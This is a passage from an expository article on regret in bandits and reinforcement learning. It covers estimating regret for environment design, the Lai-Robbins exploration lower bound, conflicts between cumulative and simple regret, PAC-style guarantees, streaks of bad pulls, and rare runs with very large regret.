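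If the comparator's total reward does not depend on what the agent did, changing the comparator raises or lowers every agent's regret by the same amount, so the agents' ranking in a given environment stays the same. The ranking can change if the comparator must start from the state the agent has reached. Plaut and colleagues discuss this using a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. In a version with two robots, each enters one of two rooms, and the door locks behind it. In the good room, careful work earns 1 per step and hasty work earns 0.9. In the bad room, all work earns 0. The first robot enters the bad room. The second enters the good room and works hastily on 50 of its 100 steps.

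| | Regret if the comparator acts in the robot's room | Regret if the comparator chooses its own room |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in the bad room | 0 | 100 |
| Robot in the good room | 5 | 5 |

The first robot scores better on the first measure because no policy could have done better in the bad room. Plaut and colleagues reject this comparison for high-stakes uses because it does not penalize the mistake that mattered most. In their definition, the agent and the mentor start in the same state and then follow separate paths.

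### When nobody knows the optimal return

A researcher who designs a bandit for an experiment knows its best arm. In larger problems the optimal return is usually unknown, so practitioners have to estimate regret. This is a common difficulty in unsupervised environment design, where a program picks the environments, called levels, on which an agent trains. Many of these programs are designed to pick levels where the agent's regret is high. An impossible level has no regret, because even an optimal policy fails, and a level the agent has mastered has almost none. In principle, then, high regret should identify levels on which the agent can still improve.

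One way to estimate regret is to train a second agent and measure how much better it does. Two scores that take less compute are more common. Positive value loss averages how far results exceed the agent's predictions, counting only the steps where they do. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the agent's predicted return from the best return it has achieved on the level.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both scores on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They collected 2,500 levels, with the robot's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, whereas true regret on solvable levels should fall. Positive value loss was noisy and gave high scores to many levels the robot had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot predicts its returns badly because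 it sees only a small part of its surroundings.

Two popular training methods that use these scores, PLR and ACCEL, filled their stores of supposedly high-regret levels with ones the agent already solved 84% to 97% of the time on average. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the average true regret on these levels is at most 0.16.

True regret did much better than the approximations. For the single-robot task, Rutherford and colleagues built a version that used only solvable levels and scored each by its failure rate, which closely matches regret. It did about as well as the best method they tested, which suggests that the approximations were at fault rather than regret itself. But when they also included unsolvable levels, the same score performed poorly because it gave high scores to those levels.

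Their own method scores a level by its learnability, p × (1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score is highest for levels that the agent solves half the time. The method beat the existing ones on the hardest solvable levels, but it needs many extra trial runs and works only where each attempt either succeeds or fails. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that learnability is zero for a level the agent has never solved, even if the level is solvable and worth practising.

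Other researchers have tried to improve the estimate of regret. *TRACED* (2025) adds a term for errors in predicting what happens next, which positive value loss leaves out. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) compare the agent's highest estimate of the return so far with a later one to detect when its prospects get worse. In their experiments, this method found harder levels and trained better agents. The estimates can be too high on impossible levels, so they give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, which may also exclude levels that are difficult but solvable.

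Even an exact calculation can mislead if the comparator has information that the agent can't get. Suppose the exit of a maze is behind one of two identical doors, and the agent can open only one. The optimal policy for each particular maze opens the correct door. The agent can only guess, so its regret stays at half the reward for getting out, however long it trains. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) calls this problem regret stagnation, in which the score stays high although there is nothing left to learn.

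### One environment or many

Agents ranked by regret in one environment may rank differently in another. Osband and colleagues illustrate exploration with a grid in which a diver can reach a chest that holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. Reaching and opening the chest reduces the total reward by a further 0.01. In a simplified version, the diver already knows the way but not what is in the chest. A cautious agent never goes to the chest, while a curious agent opens it in the first episode and returns only if it found treasure.

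| Regret over 100 episodes | Treasure | Bomb | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent | 99 | 0 | 49.5 |
| Curious agent | 0 | 1.01 | 0.505 |

Neither agent is better in both environments. Bayesian regret ranks them by averaging regret over a prior, which Osband and colleagues describe as capturing the beliefs of the algorithm's designer. If the prior makes the two environments equally likely, the curious agent has much lower Bayesian regret. The cautious agent would have the lower Bayesian regret only if the designer put the chance of treasure below about 1%.

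Regret also depends on the number of episodes. Over a single episode, if the two environments are equally likely, the cautious agent has a Bayesian regret of 0.495 and the curious one 0.505, because the curious agent has no later episode in which to use what it discovers. A designer who does not trust any prior can compare worst-case regret instead. Over 100 episodes, this is 99 for the cautious agent and 1.01 for the curious one, so an agent has to open the chest to have low regret in both environments.

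## What low regret on every problem requires of an agent

An agent can have zero regret on a single problem by luck, as the cautious diver does when the chest holds a bomb. A doctor who gives every patient the new treatment without testing it has zero regret when that treatment is better, but would lose 0.25 on every patient if the two treatments' average outcomes were swapped. To do well in both cases, the doctor has to try both treatments.

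In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins derived a minimum number of times an agent must pull each inferior arm, assuming only that it has low regret on every problem in some class. Their theorem is the best argument that regret is related to exploration.

### The Lai-Robbins theorem

The theorem applies to bandits whose rewards are independent draws from fixed distributions. The agent doesn't know these distributions, but it knows a class they belong to. The simplest case is the class of Bernoulli distributions, where each arm gives a reward of 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise.

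The agent must also be consistent, meaning that on every problem in the class, its expected number of pulls of each inferior arm grows more slowly than any positive power of T, even T^0.01. An algorithm with logarithmic regret on every problem is consistent. The greedy algorithm and epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε are not, because their regret can grow linearly.

For a consistent agent and any Bernoulli problem, the theorem gives a minimum for each inferior arm a when T is large:

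E[N(a)] ≥ approximately ln(T) / kl(μ(a), μ(best))

More precisely, the expected count must eventually exceed 99% of the right-hand side, or any other percentage below 100. Multiplying each arm's minimum count by its gap and adding up the results gives a lower bound on regret.

The denominator is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how quickly data from one distribution provide evidence against another. For Bernoulli distributions with averages p and q, it is

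kl(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose an arm succeeds 80% of the time and the agent wants to rule out a success rate of 85%. Each success shifts the odds towards 85% by a factor of 0.85/0.80, and each failure shifts them towards 80% by a factor of 0.20/0.15. After ten typical pulls, with eight successes and two failures, the odds move towards 80% by a factor of only 1.09. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this shift per pull, about 0.009 here. When two success rates are close, the divergence is small, so the agent needs many pulls to tell them apart.

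The required amount of exploration depends on the class of reward distributions the agent allows for. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) proves the theorem for any class. The denominator is the smallest KL divergence between the arm's distribution and any distribution in the class with an average above that of the best arm. If the class contains no such distribution, the theorem gives no minimum. An agent that knows the best arm's average in advance, but not which arm has it, can keep its regret bounded forever. Low regret therefore requires an agent to explore only to the extent that its assumptions allow another arm to be better.

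### Why fewer pulls are not enough

The proof compares the agent's behaviour on two problems. Suppose arm A has an average reward of 0.85 and arm B has 0.80. In an alternative problem, A is the same but B has an average of 0.86, which makes it the better arm. Since A is the same in both problems, the agent can only find out which one it faces by pulling B.

Suppose the agent pulls B just n times in the original problem. In the alternative problem, B will sometimes have bad luck and produce results typical of an average of 0.80. The probability of this is roughly e^(−n × kl(0.80, 0.86)). The agent will then behave as it did in the original problem and pull A almost every time, although A is now inferior. On average it pulls A at least about

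T × e^(−n × kl(0.80, 0.86))

times in the alternative problem. Consistency requires this number to grow more slowly than any power of T, so n must be at least about ln(T)/kl(0.80, 0.86). With half as many pulls, the probability of being misled would be 1/√T and the agent would pull the wrong arm about √T times, which is too many.

The argument works for any alternative average above 0.85. The closer the alternative is to 0.85, the harder it is to distinguish from 0.80 and the more pulls the agent needs. As the alternative approaches 0.85, the minimum number of pulls approaches ln(T)/kl(0.80, 0.85), as in the theorem.

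Garivier and colleagues make this rigorous in a few lines. For any agent, they show that

E[N(B)] × KL(original B, alternative B) ≥ kl(share of B in the original, share of B in the alternative)

where each share is the expected fraction of rounds in which the agent pulls B. The left side is the information that the agent gathers about B, and the right side measures how differently it behaves in the two problems. A consistent agent's share of B must approach 0 in the original problem and 1 in the alternative. The right side then grows at least as fast as ln(T), to leading order, and the number of pulls has to keep up.

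### The minimum over a million rounds

*The Sliding Regret in Stochastic Bandits* (Boone, 2023) compares UCB with Thompson sampling on two arms with average rewards of 0.85 and 0.80. The leading term of each algorithm's regret is proportional to ln(T), which is about 13.8 for a million rounds.

| | Pulls of the worse arm | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Lai-Robbins lower bound | 1,530 | 76 |
| UCB with its bonus cut almost to half | 2,760 | 138 |
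| Standard UCB | 11,050 | 553 |

In the standard version of UCB, the bonus is √(2 ln(t)/N(a)) in round t. The better arm is soon pulled so often that its bonus almost disappears. UCB therefore keeps returning to the worse arm until that arm's bonus is about equal to the gap of 0.05, which takes 2 ln(T)/0.05² pulls. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that regret stays logarithmic for any bonus more than half this size. Even with a smaller bonus, UCB's regret stays above the lower bound because the bonus allows for any rewards between 0 and 1, including noisier ones than these arms produce. KL-UCB, which uses the KL divergence to set its confidence bounds, can get arbitrarily close to the minimum, and Thompson sampling reaches it.

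These are leading terms for very large T, so they can be far off in shorter runs. For T = 1,000, the formula gives 764 pulls of the worse arm, more than the 500 that an agent choosing at random would make. Garivier and colleagues describe three phases: regret first grows almost linearly, then goes through a transition, and finally grows logarithmically. They warn that many applications never reach the last phase, especially those with many arms. In their simulation of six arms with averages between 0.005 and 0.05, the regret of Thompson sampling stayed below the supposed lower bound unless T was extremely large.

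An algorithm is asymptotically optimal if the leading term of its regret matches the lower bound. In a two-armed problem with one better arm, the number of pulls of the worse arm determines regret, so all such algorithms must pull it the same number of times to leading order, though they can differ in when they do so. With more arms, each inferior arm has its own minimum number of pulls, and an algorithm matches the regret bound only if it matches every minimum.

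Requiring low regret on every problem rules out most of the behavior that a single regret score allows. In the five-arm example, about 2.3 million lists of visit counts gave a regret of 20 over 1,000 rounds. If the arms are Bernoulli, an asymptotically optimal algorithm over a million rounds pulls B about 311 times, C 90 times and D 27 times, for a regret of 60. Only the split between the equally good arms A and E can vary. The B agent, which never tried C or D, could not avoid them indefinitely and still be consistent.

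The agent learns least about the arms that look worst. If it had fixed these numbers of pulls in advance, its margin of error would be about 0.04 for B and 0.19 for D. That is enough to conclude that D is worse than A, but not to estimate D's value precisely.

### The same argument with states

*The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) extends the theorem to MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other. In the paper's example, the agent can go round either of two five-step loops. The inner loop has an average reward of 2 per step and the outer loop 1. In an alternative MDP, the inner loop is the same but the outer one averages 2.1. An agent that seldom goes round the outer loop can't tell the two MDPs apart, so a consistent agent has to keep going back to that loop.

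Unlike a bandit agent, an agent in an MDP can't sample an action in isolation. To reach a particular step of the outer loop, it must also take the steps before it. The lower bound is therefore the solution to an optimisation problem that minimises regret over the visit counts that the agent can achieve by moving through the MDP and that give enough evidence against every confusing alternative. Boone and Maillard also prove that a consistent agent must visit every optimal region more than logarithmically often, so it can't settle in one and neglect the others.

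The bound is hard to compute in general, and Boone and Maillard leave an algorithm that reaches it to future work. It also constrains behaviour less than the bandit version does. If the agent can gather the same evidence by two routes that add the same regret, regret need not determine which one it takes.

### Why low cumulative regret limits simple regret

Low regret on every problem also limits how much an agent can explore, and therefore how good its final recommendation can be. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates this with two kinds of trial. In a trial for a severe disease, the participants need a good treatment, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics company tests several formulas for a cream before selling one. It doesn't matter how well the others moisturise the testers' skin, so the company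 should minimise simple regret.

Their main theorem makes the conflict between these aims precise. Suppose that, on every Bernoulli problem, an agent's expected cumulative regret after n rounds is at most a constant times some function f(n). The constant may depend on the problem. Now take any three or more Bernoulli arms whose averages are all different and all below 1. For at least one ordering of these arms,

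Expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) × e^(−D × f(n))

where Δ is the smallest positive gap and D is a constant that depends on the arms and the agent. The smaller f(n) is, the larger this lower bound. The theorem has to allow for reordering because an agent that always recommends the first arm has zero simple regret whenever that arm happens to be the best.

The proof uses runs in which the best and worst arms have both failed on every pull. From its results, the agent cannot tell these two arms apart. Averaged over all the orderings, it fails to recommend the best arm at least half the time.

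Such runs are common enough to matter, because an agent with low regret soon gives up on an arm that keeps failing. Suppose the best arm has an average of 0.5 and the agent abandons it after 3 ln(n) failures in a row. The probability of that many failures is 0.5^(3 ln(n)), or about n^(−2.1). If the agent gave the arm a third of all pulls regardless of the results, the probability that every pull failed would be 0.5^(n/3), which falls exponentially.

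In the theorem, too, if f(n) is ln(n), as for UCB, then e^(−D × ln(n)) is n^(−D), so simple regret can fall no faster than a power of n. Under uniform exploration it falls exponentially. For two arms with average rewards of 0.85 and 0.80, Bubeck and colleagues' upper bound on simple regret under uniform exploration is 0.05 × e^(−0.00125 × n), which is about 0.0000002 after 10,000 pulls. But cumulative regret over those pulls is 250, while the leading term of an asymptotically optimal algorithm's cumulative regret is only 51.

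### How serious the conflict is

The advantage of uniform exploration may appear only in very long runs. In Bubeck and colleagues' simulations with 20 arms, UCB had lower simple regret than uniform exploration over moderate numbers of rounds, because it soon concentrated on the few arms that might be best, while uniform exploration gave each arm a twentieth of the pulls. By the time uniform exploration does better, simple regret may be too small to matter.

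The conflict also nearly disappears if the score is the worst simple regret over all problems. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2025) points out that algorithms with the best cumulative regret can then have the best simple regret too, up to constant factors. An agent can recommend each arm with a probability equal to its share of the pulls, which makes its expected simple regret equal to its cumulative regret divided by n. Cumulative regret of order √n then becomes simple regret of order 1/√n, and no algorithm can improve on that rate for every problem. The exponential advantage exists only when the gaps stay fixed, but the worst problems have gaps that shrink as n grows, so even uniform exploration can't identify the best arm reliably.

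*Beyond No Regret* (2021) constructs MDPs with S states in which an agent that learns by running a low-regret algorithm needs about 2^S samples to find the optimal policy. Moca, an algorithm designed to find good policies, needs a number of samples that grows only as a power of S. It takes very bad actions if they are informative. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that researchers can't simply convert a regret bound for a particular MDP into a bound on the samples needed to find a good policy. In one MDP it describes, this conversion gives a number of samples too small for any correct algorithm.

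Shahverdikondori and colleagues prove that an agent faces a stronger conflict when it has to find out which variables cause a reward. For example, an agent might face a row of switches that stay off unless something turns them on. It can set k of them in each round. Turning on one particular set of k switches turns on all the others, and only this choice brings a reward. Once every switch is on, the agent can't tell which of them the reward depends on. To find out, it has to try combinations that bring no reward.

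The agent's regret must grow linearly with T if its probability of naming the wrong causes is to fall exponentially, as it can under uniform exploration. Shahverdikondori and colleagues acknowledge that they chose an extreme example. If each switch sometimes changed by chance, the best action would also reveal something about the causes, and the conflict might be weaker.

### When the task changes

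The conflict also gets worse when people change the task after the agent has collected its data. Xu, Zhang and Murphy (2024), in *The Fallacy of Minimizing Cumulative Regret in the Sequential Task Setting*, study an agent that learns during a first task of T steps and then recommends a fixed policy for a second task. In one example, a health app first rewards the agent when users behave healthily. The designers then find that too few users respond to the app's messages, so they change the reward to take the response rate into account. Users respond to each action as before, but a different action may now be best.

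If the task stays the same, an agent can have cumulative regret of order √T in the first task and simple regret of order 1/√T in the second. Xu and colleagues show that if the reward changes, then in the worst case

simple regret × √(cumulative regret) ≥ a constant

An agent with cumulative regret of order √T then has simple regret of at least order T^(−1/4), whereas pure exploration would achieve order T^(−1/2). For a first task of 10,000 steps, these are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

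The difference comes from how much reward an agent gives up to get information. To tell whether one arm is 0.01 better or worse than another, an agent needs roughly 1/0.01², or 10,000, pulls. If the task stays the same, each pull of the worse arm adds only 0.01 to regret, for a total of 100. But if an arm loses 0.2 per pull in the first task and could be 0.01 better or worse than the other arm in the second, the same 10,000 pulls add 2,000 to regret in the first task. An agent that minimises its regret in that task will avoid them.

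Xu and colleagues tested this by simulating UCB with and without random exploration in 10% of rounds. With ordinary UCB, average regret in the first task fell towards zero, but simple regret in the second stayed constant. Adding random exploration made simple regret fall towards zero, while average regret in the first task stayed constant. They chose the arms to bring out this conflict, and they note that some problems are much harder than others. If the same arm is best in both tasks, even an agent that has explored little may recommend it.

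How much extra exploration is worthwhile depends on the lengths of the two tasks. Suppose the second task lasts a million steps. Ignoring constants, Xu and colleagues' results imply that the agent should only explore if the first task has fewer than about 10,000 steps. If the first task also lasts a million steps, the agent should choose at random about 1% of the time. Once the first task is longer than about 100 million steps, extra exploration is no longer worthwhile, because an ordinary low-regret algorithm already collects enough data for the second task.

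## When exploratory mistakes happen and how large they are

An agent that loses 1 unit of reward in each of ten episodes has a regret of 10, and so does an agent that loses 0.01 units in each of a thousand episodes. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, consider this a serious weakness for medical uses. If each episode is a course of drug treatment, the ten large losses might be severe complications and the thousand small ones minor side effects. A doctor would want to know which an algorithm causes.

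### Counting mistakes by size

Another way to score an agent is to count the episodes in which it loses more than a chosen threshold ε. With ε = 0.5, the agent with the large losses makes 10 mistakes and the other makes none. With ε = 0.005, the counts are 10 and 1,000.

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee limits the number of episodes that lose more than ε. The designer chooses ε and a small probability of failure δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of such episodes stays below a fixed bound, however long the agent runs. The bound may grow as ε shrinks, but no faster than some power of 1/ε. Losses of ε or less don't count, and many PAC algorithms stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best. With ε = 0.1, such an agent could lose 0.05 in every episode, for a regret of 50,000 over a million episodes.

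A regret bound has the opposite weakness. Dann and colleagues prove that if a bound keeps growing with the number of episodes, however slowly, an algorithm can satisfy it and still make infinitely many mistakes of the same size, provided they are spaced far enough apart. Suppose the bound after T episodes is √T, and a bad policy earns 1 less reward per episode than an optimal one. An agent can use the bad policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and an optimal policy in all the others. Its regret never exceeds √T, but it makes 1,000 mistakes in a million episodes, and the last, in the millionth episode, loses as much reward as the first.

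That agent would have to know the optimal policy already, so the example only shows what the bound permits. But Dann and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small ε and sublinear expected regret on every two-armed bandit with rewards of 0 or 1. An agent with sublinear expected regret on every problem has to keep trying inferior arms, for much the same reason as in the proof of the Lai-Robbins theorem.

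Their alternative, Uniform-PAC, avoids this by allowing the agent to fail completely with probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the limit on the number of mistakes must hold for every ε at once. If the limit is 100/ε², for example, at most 400 episodes lose more than 0.5 and at most 10,000 lose more than 0.1. Mistakes above any fixed size must then eventually stop, so the agent's policies converge to optimal ones. Adding up the losses allowed at every size also limits regret, in this example to about 20√T over T episodes. An ordinary PAC bound of the same form guarantees regret of order T^(2/3) at best, and only when ε is chosen to match the number of episodes.

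Most optimistic algorithms are not Uniform-PAC because their confidence bounds contain the logarithm of the number of episodes so far. This makes the bonus of a neglected action grow until the agent tries it again. Dann and colleagues designed an algorithm, UBEV, whose bonus depends only on the number of times n the agent has tried the action, and is roughly proportional to √(ln(ln n)/n). The bonus stays the same between trials, so the agent may never have to return to a bad action. In experiments on randomly generated MDPs with up to 200 states, UBEV learned much faster than an algorithm that differed essentially only in the size of this bonus.

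Uniform-PAC still doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. In the example, any of the 400 episodes that lose more than 0.5 could come after the millionth. In *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this is unacceptable in a clinical trial, where patients should get better treatments as the data accumulate. They propose a guarantee that keeps the loss in each round t within a limit that shrinks over time. The fastest-shrinking limit an algorithm can guarantee on every bandit shrinks at a rate of about 1/√t. With a limit of 10/√t, for example, no round after the 10,000th could lose more than 0.1.

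Liu and colleagues show that algorithms that permanently eliminate arms can achieve this rate, up to logarithmic factors. Optimistic algorithms can't, even one that is close to the best possible by the Uniform-PAC standard, because they may return to a bad arm late in the run. But an agent that eliminates arms has a small probability of permanently discarding the best one, so its expected regret can't stay sublinear forever.

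### Bad pulls in streaks

Two algorithms can also make the same number of mistakes, of the same size, but at different times. KL-UCB and Thompson sampling both match the Lai-Robbins minimum to leading order. But in the earlier example of two arms with average rewards of 0.85 and 0.80, KL-UCB tends to pull the worse arm many times in a row, while Thompson sampling spreads these pulls out.

Boone measures this difference with the sliding regret. Take a window of W rounds, add up the gaps of the arms pulled in it, and slide the window along an endless run. The sliding regret is the largest total that keeps recurring, however late in the run:

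Sliding regret = lim sup, as t → ∞, of the pseudo-regret in rounds t + 1 to t + W

An algorithm with sublinear regret on every problem must keep returning to the worse arm, so its sliding regret is at least one gap (the difference between the arms' mean rewards). Over a window of W rounds, it is at most W gaps, which would mean pulling the worse arm in every round. Thompson sampling reaches the minimum and KL-UCB the maximum. For a window of 100 rounds and a gap of 0.05, Thompson sampling's sliding regret is therefore 0.05 and KL-UCB's is 5.

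| | Bad pulls in the worst recurring window | Sliding regret |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1 | 0.05 |
| KL-UCB | 100 | 5 |

Thompson sampling spreads out its bad pulls because the result of one hardly changes the chance of another. By round t it has pulled the worse arm about 110 × ln(t) times, so the chance of a bad pull in a given round is about 110/t, or about one in 9,000 after a million rounds. If the worse arm then gives a reward of 1, the chance of pulling it again rises by about 6%, and if it gives 0, the chance falls by about 25%. Either way, another bad pull soon afterwards is unlikely. The chance of two bad pulls within the same 100 rounds falls like 1/t², which has a finite sum over all rounds, so such pairs eventually stop. Single bad pulls never stop, because their chance falls only like 1/t, which has an infinite sum.

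KL-UCB chooses arms deterministically. For each arm, it calculates an index, the highest average reward still plausible given the results so far, and pulls the arm with the highest index. A streak of bad pulls develops as follows, where n is the number of times the agent has already pulled the worse arm.

1. While the agent pulls the better arm, the worse arm's index slowly rises with ln(t). Eventually it just passes the better arm's index, and the agent pulls the worse arm.
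2. The extra pull makes the estimate more precise, which lowers the index by about 0.023/n. But if the reward is 1, the arm's average also rises, and this adds about 0.178/n. Overall the index goes up by 0.155/n.
3. The better arm's index has hardly moved, because the agent has not pulled that arm. The worse arm is still ahead, so the agent pulls it again.
4. A reward of 0 lowers the worse arm's index by about 0.734/n. This ends the streak unless earlier successes have built up a big enough lead. Five successes in a row are enough to outweigh one failure.

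The streak continues while more than about 82.6% of its pulls succeed. The arm's true success rate is 80%, so every streak ends, but luck can prolong it. A rough calculation based on Boone's analysis suggests that more than half of these streaks end within four pulls, while about one in 25 lasts for at least 100. The average is about 19 pulls. After a million rounds, Thompson sampling makes a bad pull about once every 9,000 rounds, whereas KL-UCB starts a streak of bad pulls once every 170,000 rounds.

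Boone proves that a wide class of index rules, including standard UCB, has the highest possible sliding regret. The difference depends on whether a few recent rewards can greatly change the probability of the next choice. Randomness alone doesn't explain it, because EXP3 also chooses at random but falls between the two patterns in Boone's simulations.

If the arms are drugs, several patients in a row get the worse one during a streak. Boone considers this unfair to them, and adds that a patient who knew the algorithm had recently switched to the worse drug could wait for the streak to end. The total number of patients who get the worse drug is about the same under both algorithms.

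Sliding regret measures how bad a recurring streak can be, but not how often it happens. An alternative is to average the regret over the rounds that follow the start of a streak. KL-UCB plays the worse arm in about 13 of the next 100 rounds on average, which gives an average regret of about 0.6. For Thompson sampling, this average regret is 0.05 in the limit.

### Long bad phases in Markov decision processes

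This average comes from work on MDPs, where long periods of bad behaviour are harder to avoid. *The Regret of Exploration and the Control of Bad Episodes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2023) introduced it as the regret of exploration. An agent sometimes drops an optimal policy for one that may take suboptimal actions. The regret of exploration is the largest expected regret over the next T steps that keeps recurring at such moments, however late in the run.

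Optimistic algorithms for MDPs work in phases. At the start of each phase, the agent considers every MDP that is consistent with its data and finds the policy with the highest average reward in any of them. It then follows this policy until some rule ends the phase. Most of these algorithms use the doubling rule, which ends a phase when the agent has doubled its number of visits to some state-action pair.

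The doubling rule makes bad phases longer and longer. Suppose the agent has taken one bad action in a policy 200 times and all the policy's other actions far more often. When it follows this policy, it takes the bad action another 200 times before it reconsiders. The next time it returns to the policy, it takes the bad action 400 times, and the time after that 800. Total regret can still grow logarithmically because the returns become rarer as the phases become longer. But for any T, the bad phases eventually last longer than T steps, so the agent spends all T steps on a bad policy. In their later paper, Boone and Gaujal prove that the regret of exploration therefore grows in proportion to T. Their proof covers MDPs in which every policy keeps visiting every state and the agent can never stop exploring.

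Their 2023 solution ended a phase when the current policy no longer looked nearly as good as the best one consistent with the data. This brought the regret of exploration down to order ln(T), but they proved it only for MDPs with deterministic transitions. The method also requires the agent to keep recalculating the best policy, which is slow.

The 2025 paper replaces this test with the vanishing multiplicative rule. Instead of waiting for the number of visits to double, the agent ends a phase when

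visits to a pair now > (1 + f) × visits to that pair at the start of the phase

where f shrinks as the run goes on. In their experiments, Boone and Gaujal used f = √(ln(t)/t), which is about 0.0037 after a million steps. An action taken 200 times before the phase then needs only one more visit to end it, while an action taken 500,000 times needs about 1,860. In a long run, the agent takes bad actions only a logarithmic number of times. As long as f shrinks faster than 1/ln(t), a single new trial of a bad action is eventually enough to end the phase.

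Ending the phase early helps because each trial of a rarely used action greatly narrows the range of plausible values for it. After a few trials, the bad policy usually no longer looks best, and the agent drops it at the next recalculation. With the doubling rule, the agent collects the same evidence but does not act on it until the phase ends. A few more trials of an action the agent has used very often hardly narrow its range, so the agent keeps the good policy. Boone and Gaujal use this difference between rarely and often used actions to prove that the regret of exploration grows only like ln(T).

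With this change, the guarantee on worst-case regret keeps its order, and the guarantee for a particular MDP gets worse only by a factor of ln(ln T). The result on exploration also requires either that every state be reachable in one step from every other under every action, or that the algorithm know in advance which transitions are impossible.

Boone and Gaujal tested the new rule on a three-state version of RiverSwim, a standard problem in which an agent has to swim against a current to reach the largest reward. They ran three optimistic algorithms for a million steps each, with the doubling rule and with the new one. An experiment can't run forever, so they approximated long-run behavior by ignoring the first 100,000 steps and taking the largest expected regret after any later start of exploration. This regret grew linearly with the number of steps they looked ahead under the doubling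 rule, and more slowly than linearly under the new rule for all three algorithms.

An average can be low even if a few bad phases are long. In another experiment, on a random MDP with five states, bad phases were much shorter under the new rule, but one of the algorithms still had some long ones. Boone and Gaujal note that their theorem doesn't exclude these.

### Rare runs with very large regret

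Regret can also vary greatly between runs of the same algorithm, and a high-probability bound doesn't cover the worst runs. Dann and colleagues describe an algorithm that uses one policy for the whole run, a bad one with probability δ and an optimal one otherwise. It satisfies any regret bound that only has to hold with probability 1 − δ, but its expected regret is linear.

*The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) proves that any algorithm whose expected regret matches the Lai-Robbins minimum must have rare but very bad runs. These runs usually happen because the best arm's early rewards are unusually low, which is also what misleads the greedy algorithm.

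This risk is easy to calculate for KL-UCB with the same two arms. Suppose the better arm fails on each of its first k pulls. Its index is then the value q for which k × ln(1/(1 − q)) = ln(t), which does not reach 0.80 until round 5^k. The worse arm's index is at least about 0.80, so KL-UCB will not pull the better arm again before about that round. Each further failure multiplies the wait by five and the probability of the whole sequence by 0.15.

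| Failures of the better arm at the start | Probability | Worse arm stays ahead until at least about round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 25 |
| 4 | 1 in 2,000 | 625 |
| 6 | 1 in 88,000 | 16,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 3.9 million | 390,000 |

A typical run has a regret of about 76 after a million rounds, but a run that starts with eight failures has a regret of about 19,500 by round 390,000. The probability that regret exceeds x falls roughly like x^(−1.18), where 1.18 is ln(0.15)/ln(0.20).

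The exponent is closer to −1 when the gap is smaller. For normally distributed rewards it is exactly −1 whatever the gap, so regret above 100,000 is only about ten times less likely than regret above 10,000. No algorithm with logarithmic expected regret can have a heavier tail, because if the chance of losing an amount proportional to T fell more slowly than ln(T)/T, those runs alone would make average regret grow faster than ln(T). Overestimating the worse arm is far less dangerous, because that arm would have to keep giving unusually high rewards for a large share of the run to cause a similar loss, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T.

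In *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, Panda and Agrawal (2026) extend the analysis to a version of KL-UCB for much broader classes of rewards. They prove that the tail of its regret distribution is no heavier than 1/x, and they find the exact exponent when rewards take finitely many known values. They leave the fragility of Thompson sampling to future work, though Fan and Glynn's lower bound also applies to it.

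How much rare runs with large losses add to expected regret depends on whether the algorithm's assumptions are right. If they are, the leading term comes from typical runs, and the rare ones add less. Rare runs matter more to the mean of squared regret. For normally distributed rewards, a loss of order T has a probability of about 1/T, so it contributes about T² × 1/T = T to the mean square. A low expected regret therefore gives little protection to an experimenter who considers a loss twice as large to be more than twice as bad.

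When the assumptions are wrong, the rare runs can dominate expected regret too. For example, a version of KL-UCB might assume that rewards are normally distributed with a variance of 1 when the true variance is 2. If there are two arms whose mean rewards differ by 1, it pulls the worse arm about 28 times in a typical run of a million rounds. But the probability that it pulls that arm for most of a run of T rounds is now about 1/√T, or one in 1,000 here. Each of these rare runs can include up to a million bad pulls, so they add about 1,000 to the expected regret, ignoring constants. An experimenter who ran the algorithm 100 times would probably see none of them, and would conclude that the algorithm was very good.

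A small dependence between successive rewards can have a similar effect. Fan and Glynn consider a best arm that succeeds 80% of the time and a second arm that succeeds 75%. If rewards are independent, the tail exponent is −1.16. If the best arm instead succeeds 82.5% of the time after a success and 70% after a failure, its overall rate is still 80%, but the exponent becomes −0.87. The tail is then too heavy for expected regret to stay logarithmic.

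More exploration makes these runs less likely. Fan and Glynn modify KL-UCB so that it explores 1 + b times as much, which multiplies the leading term of its expected regret by 1 + b. The tail exponent is then −(1 + b) or lower. For example, doubling exploration (b = 1) changes a tail of 1/x to 1/x² or lighter, and keeps expected regret logarithmic if the true variance is up to twice the assumed one.

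Standard UCB explores much more than KL-UCB on the arms with averages of 0.85 and 0.80, so KL-UCB has lower expected regret. But if the better arm fails nine times in a row at the start, that is enough to keep KL-UCB away from it for a million rounds. It would take more than forty failures in a row to keep UCB away for as long, because UCB's bonus is larger.

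## Measuring which actions and states an agent tried

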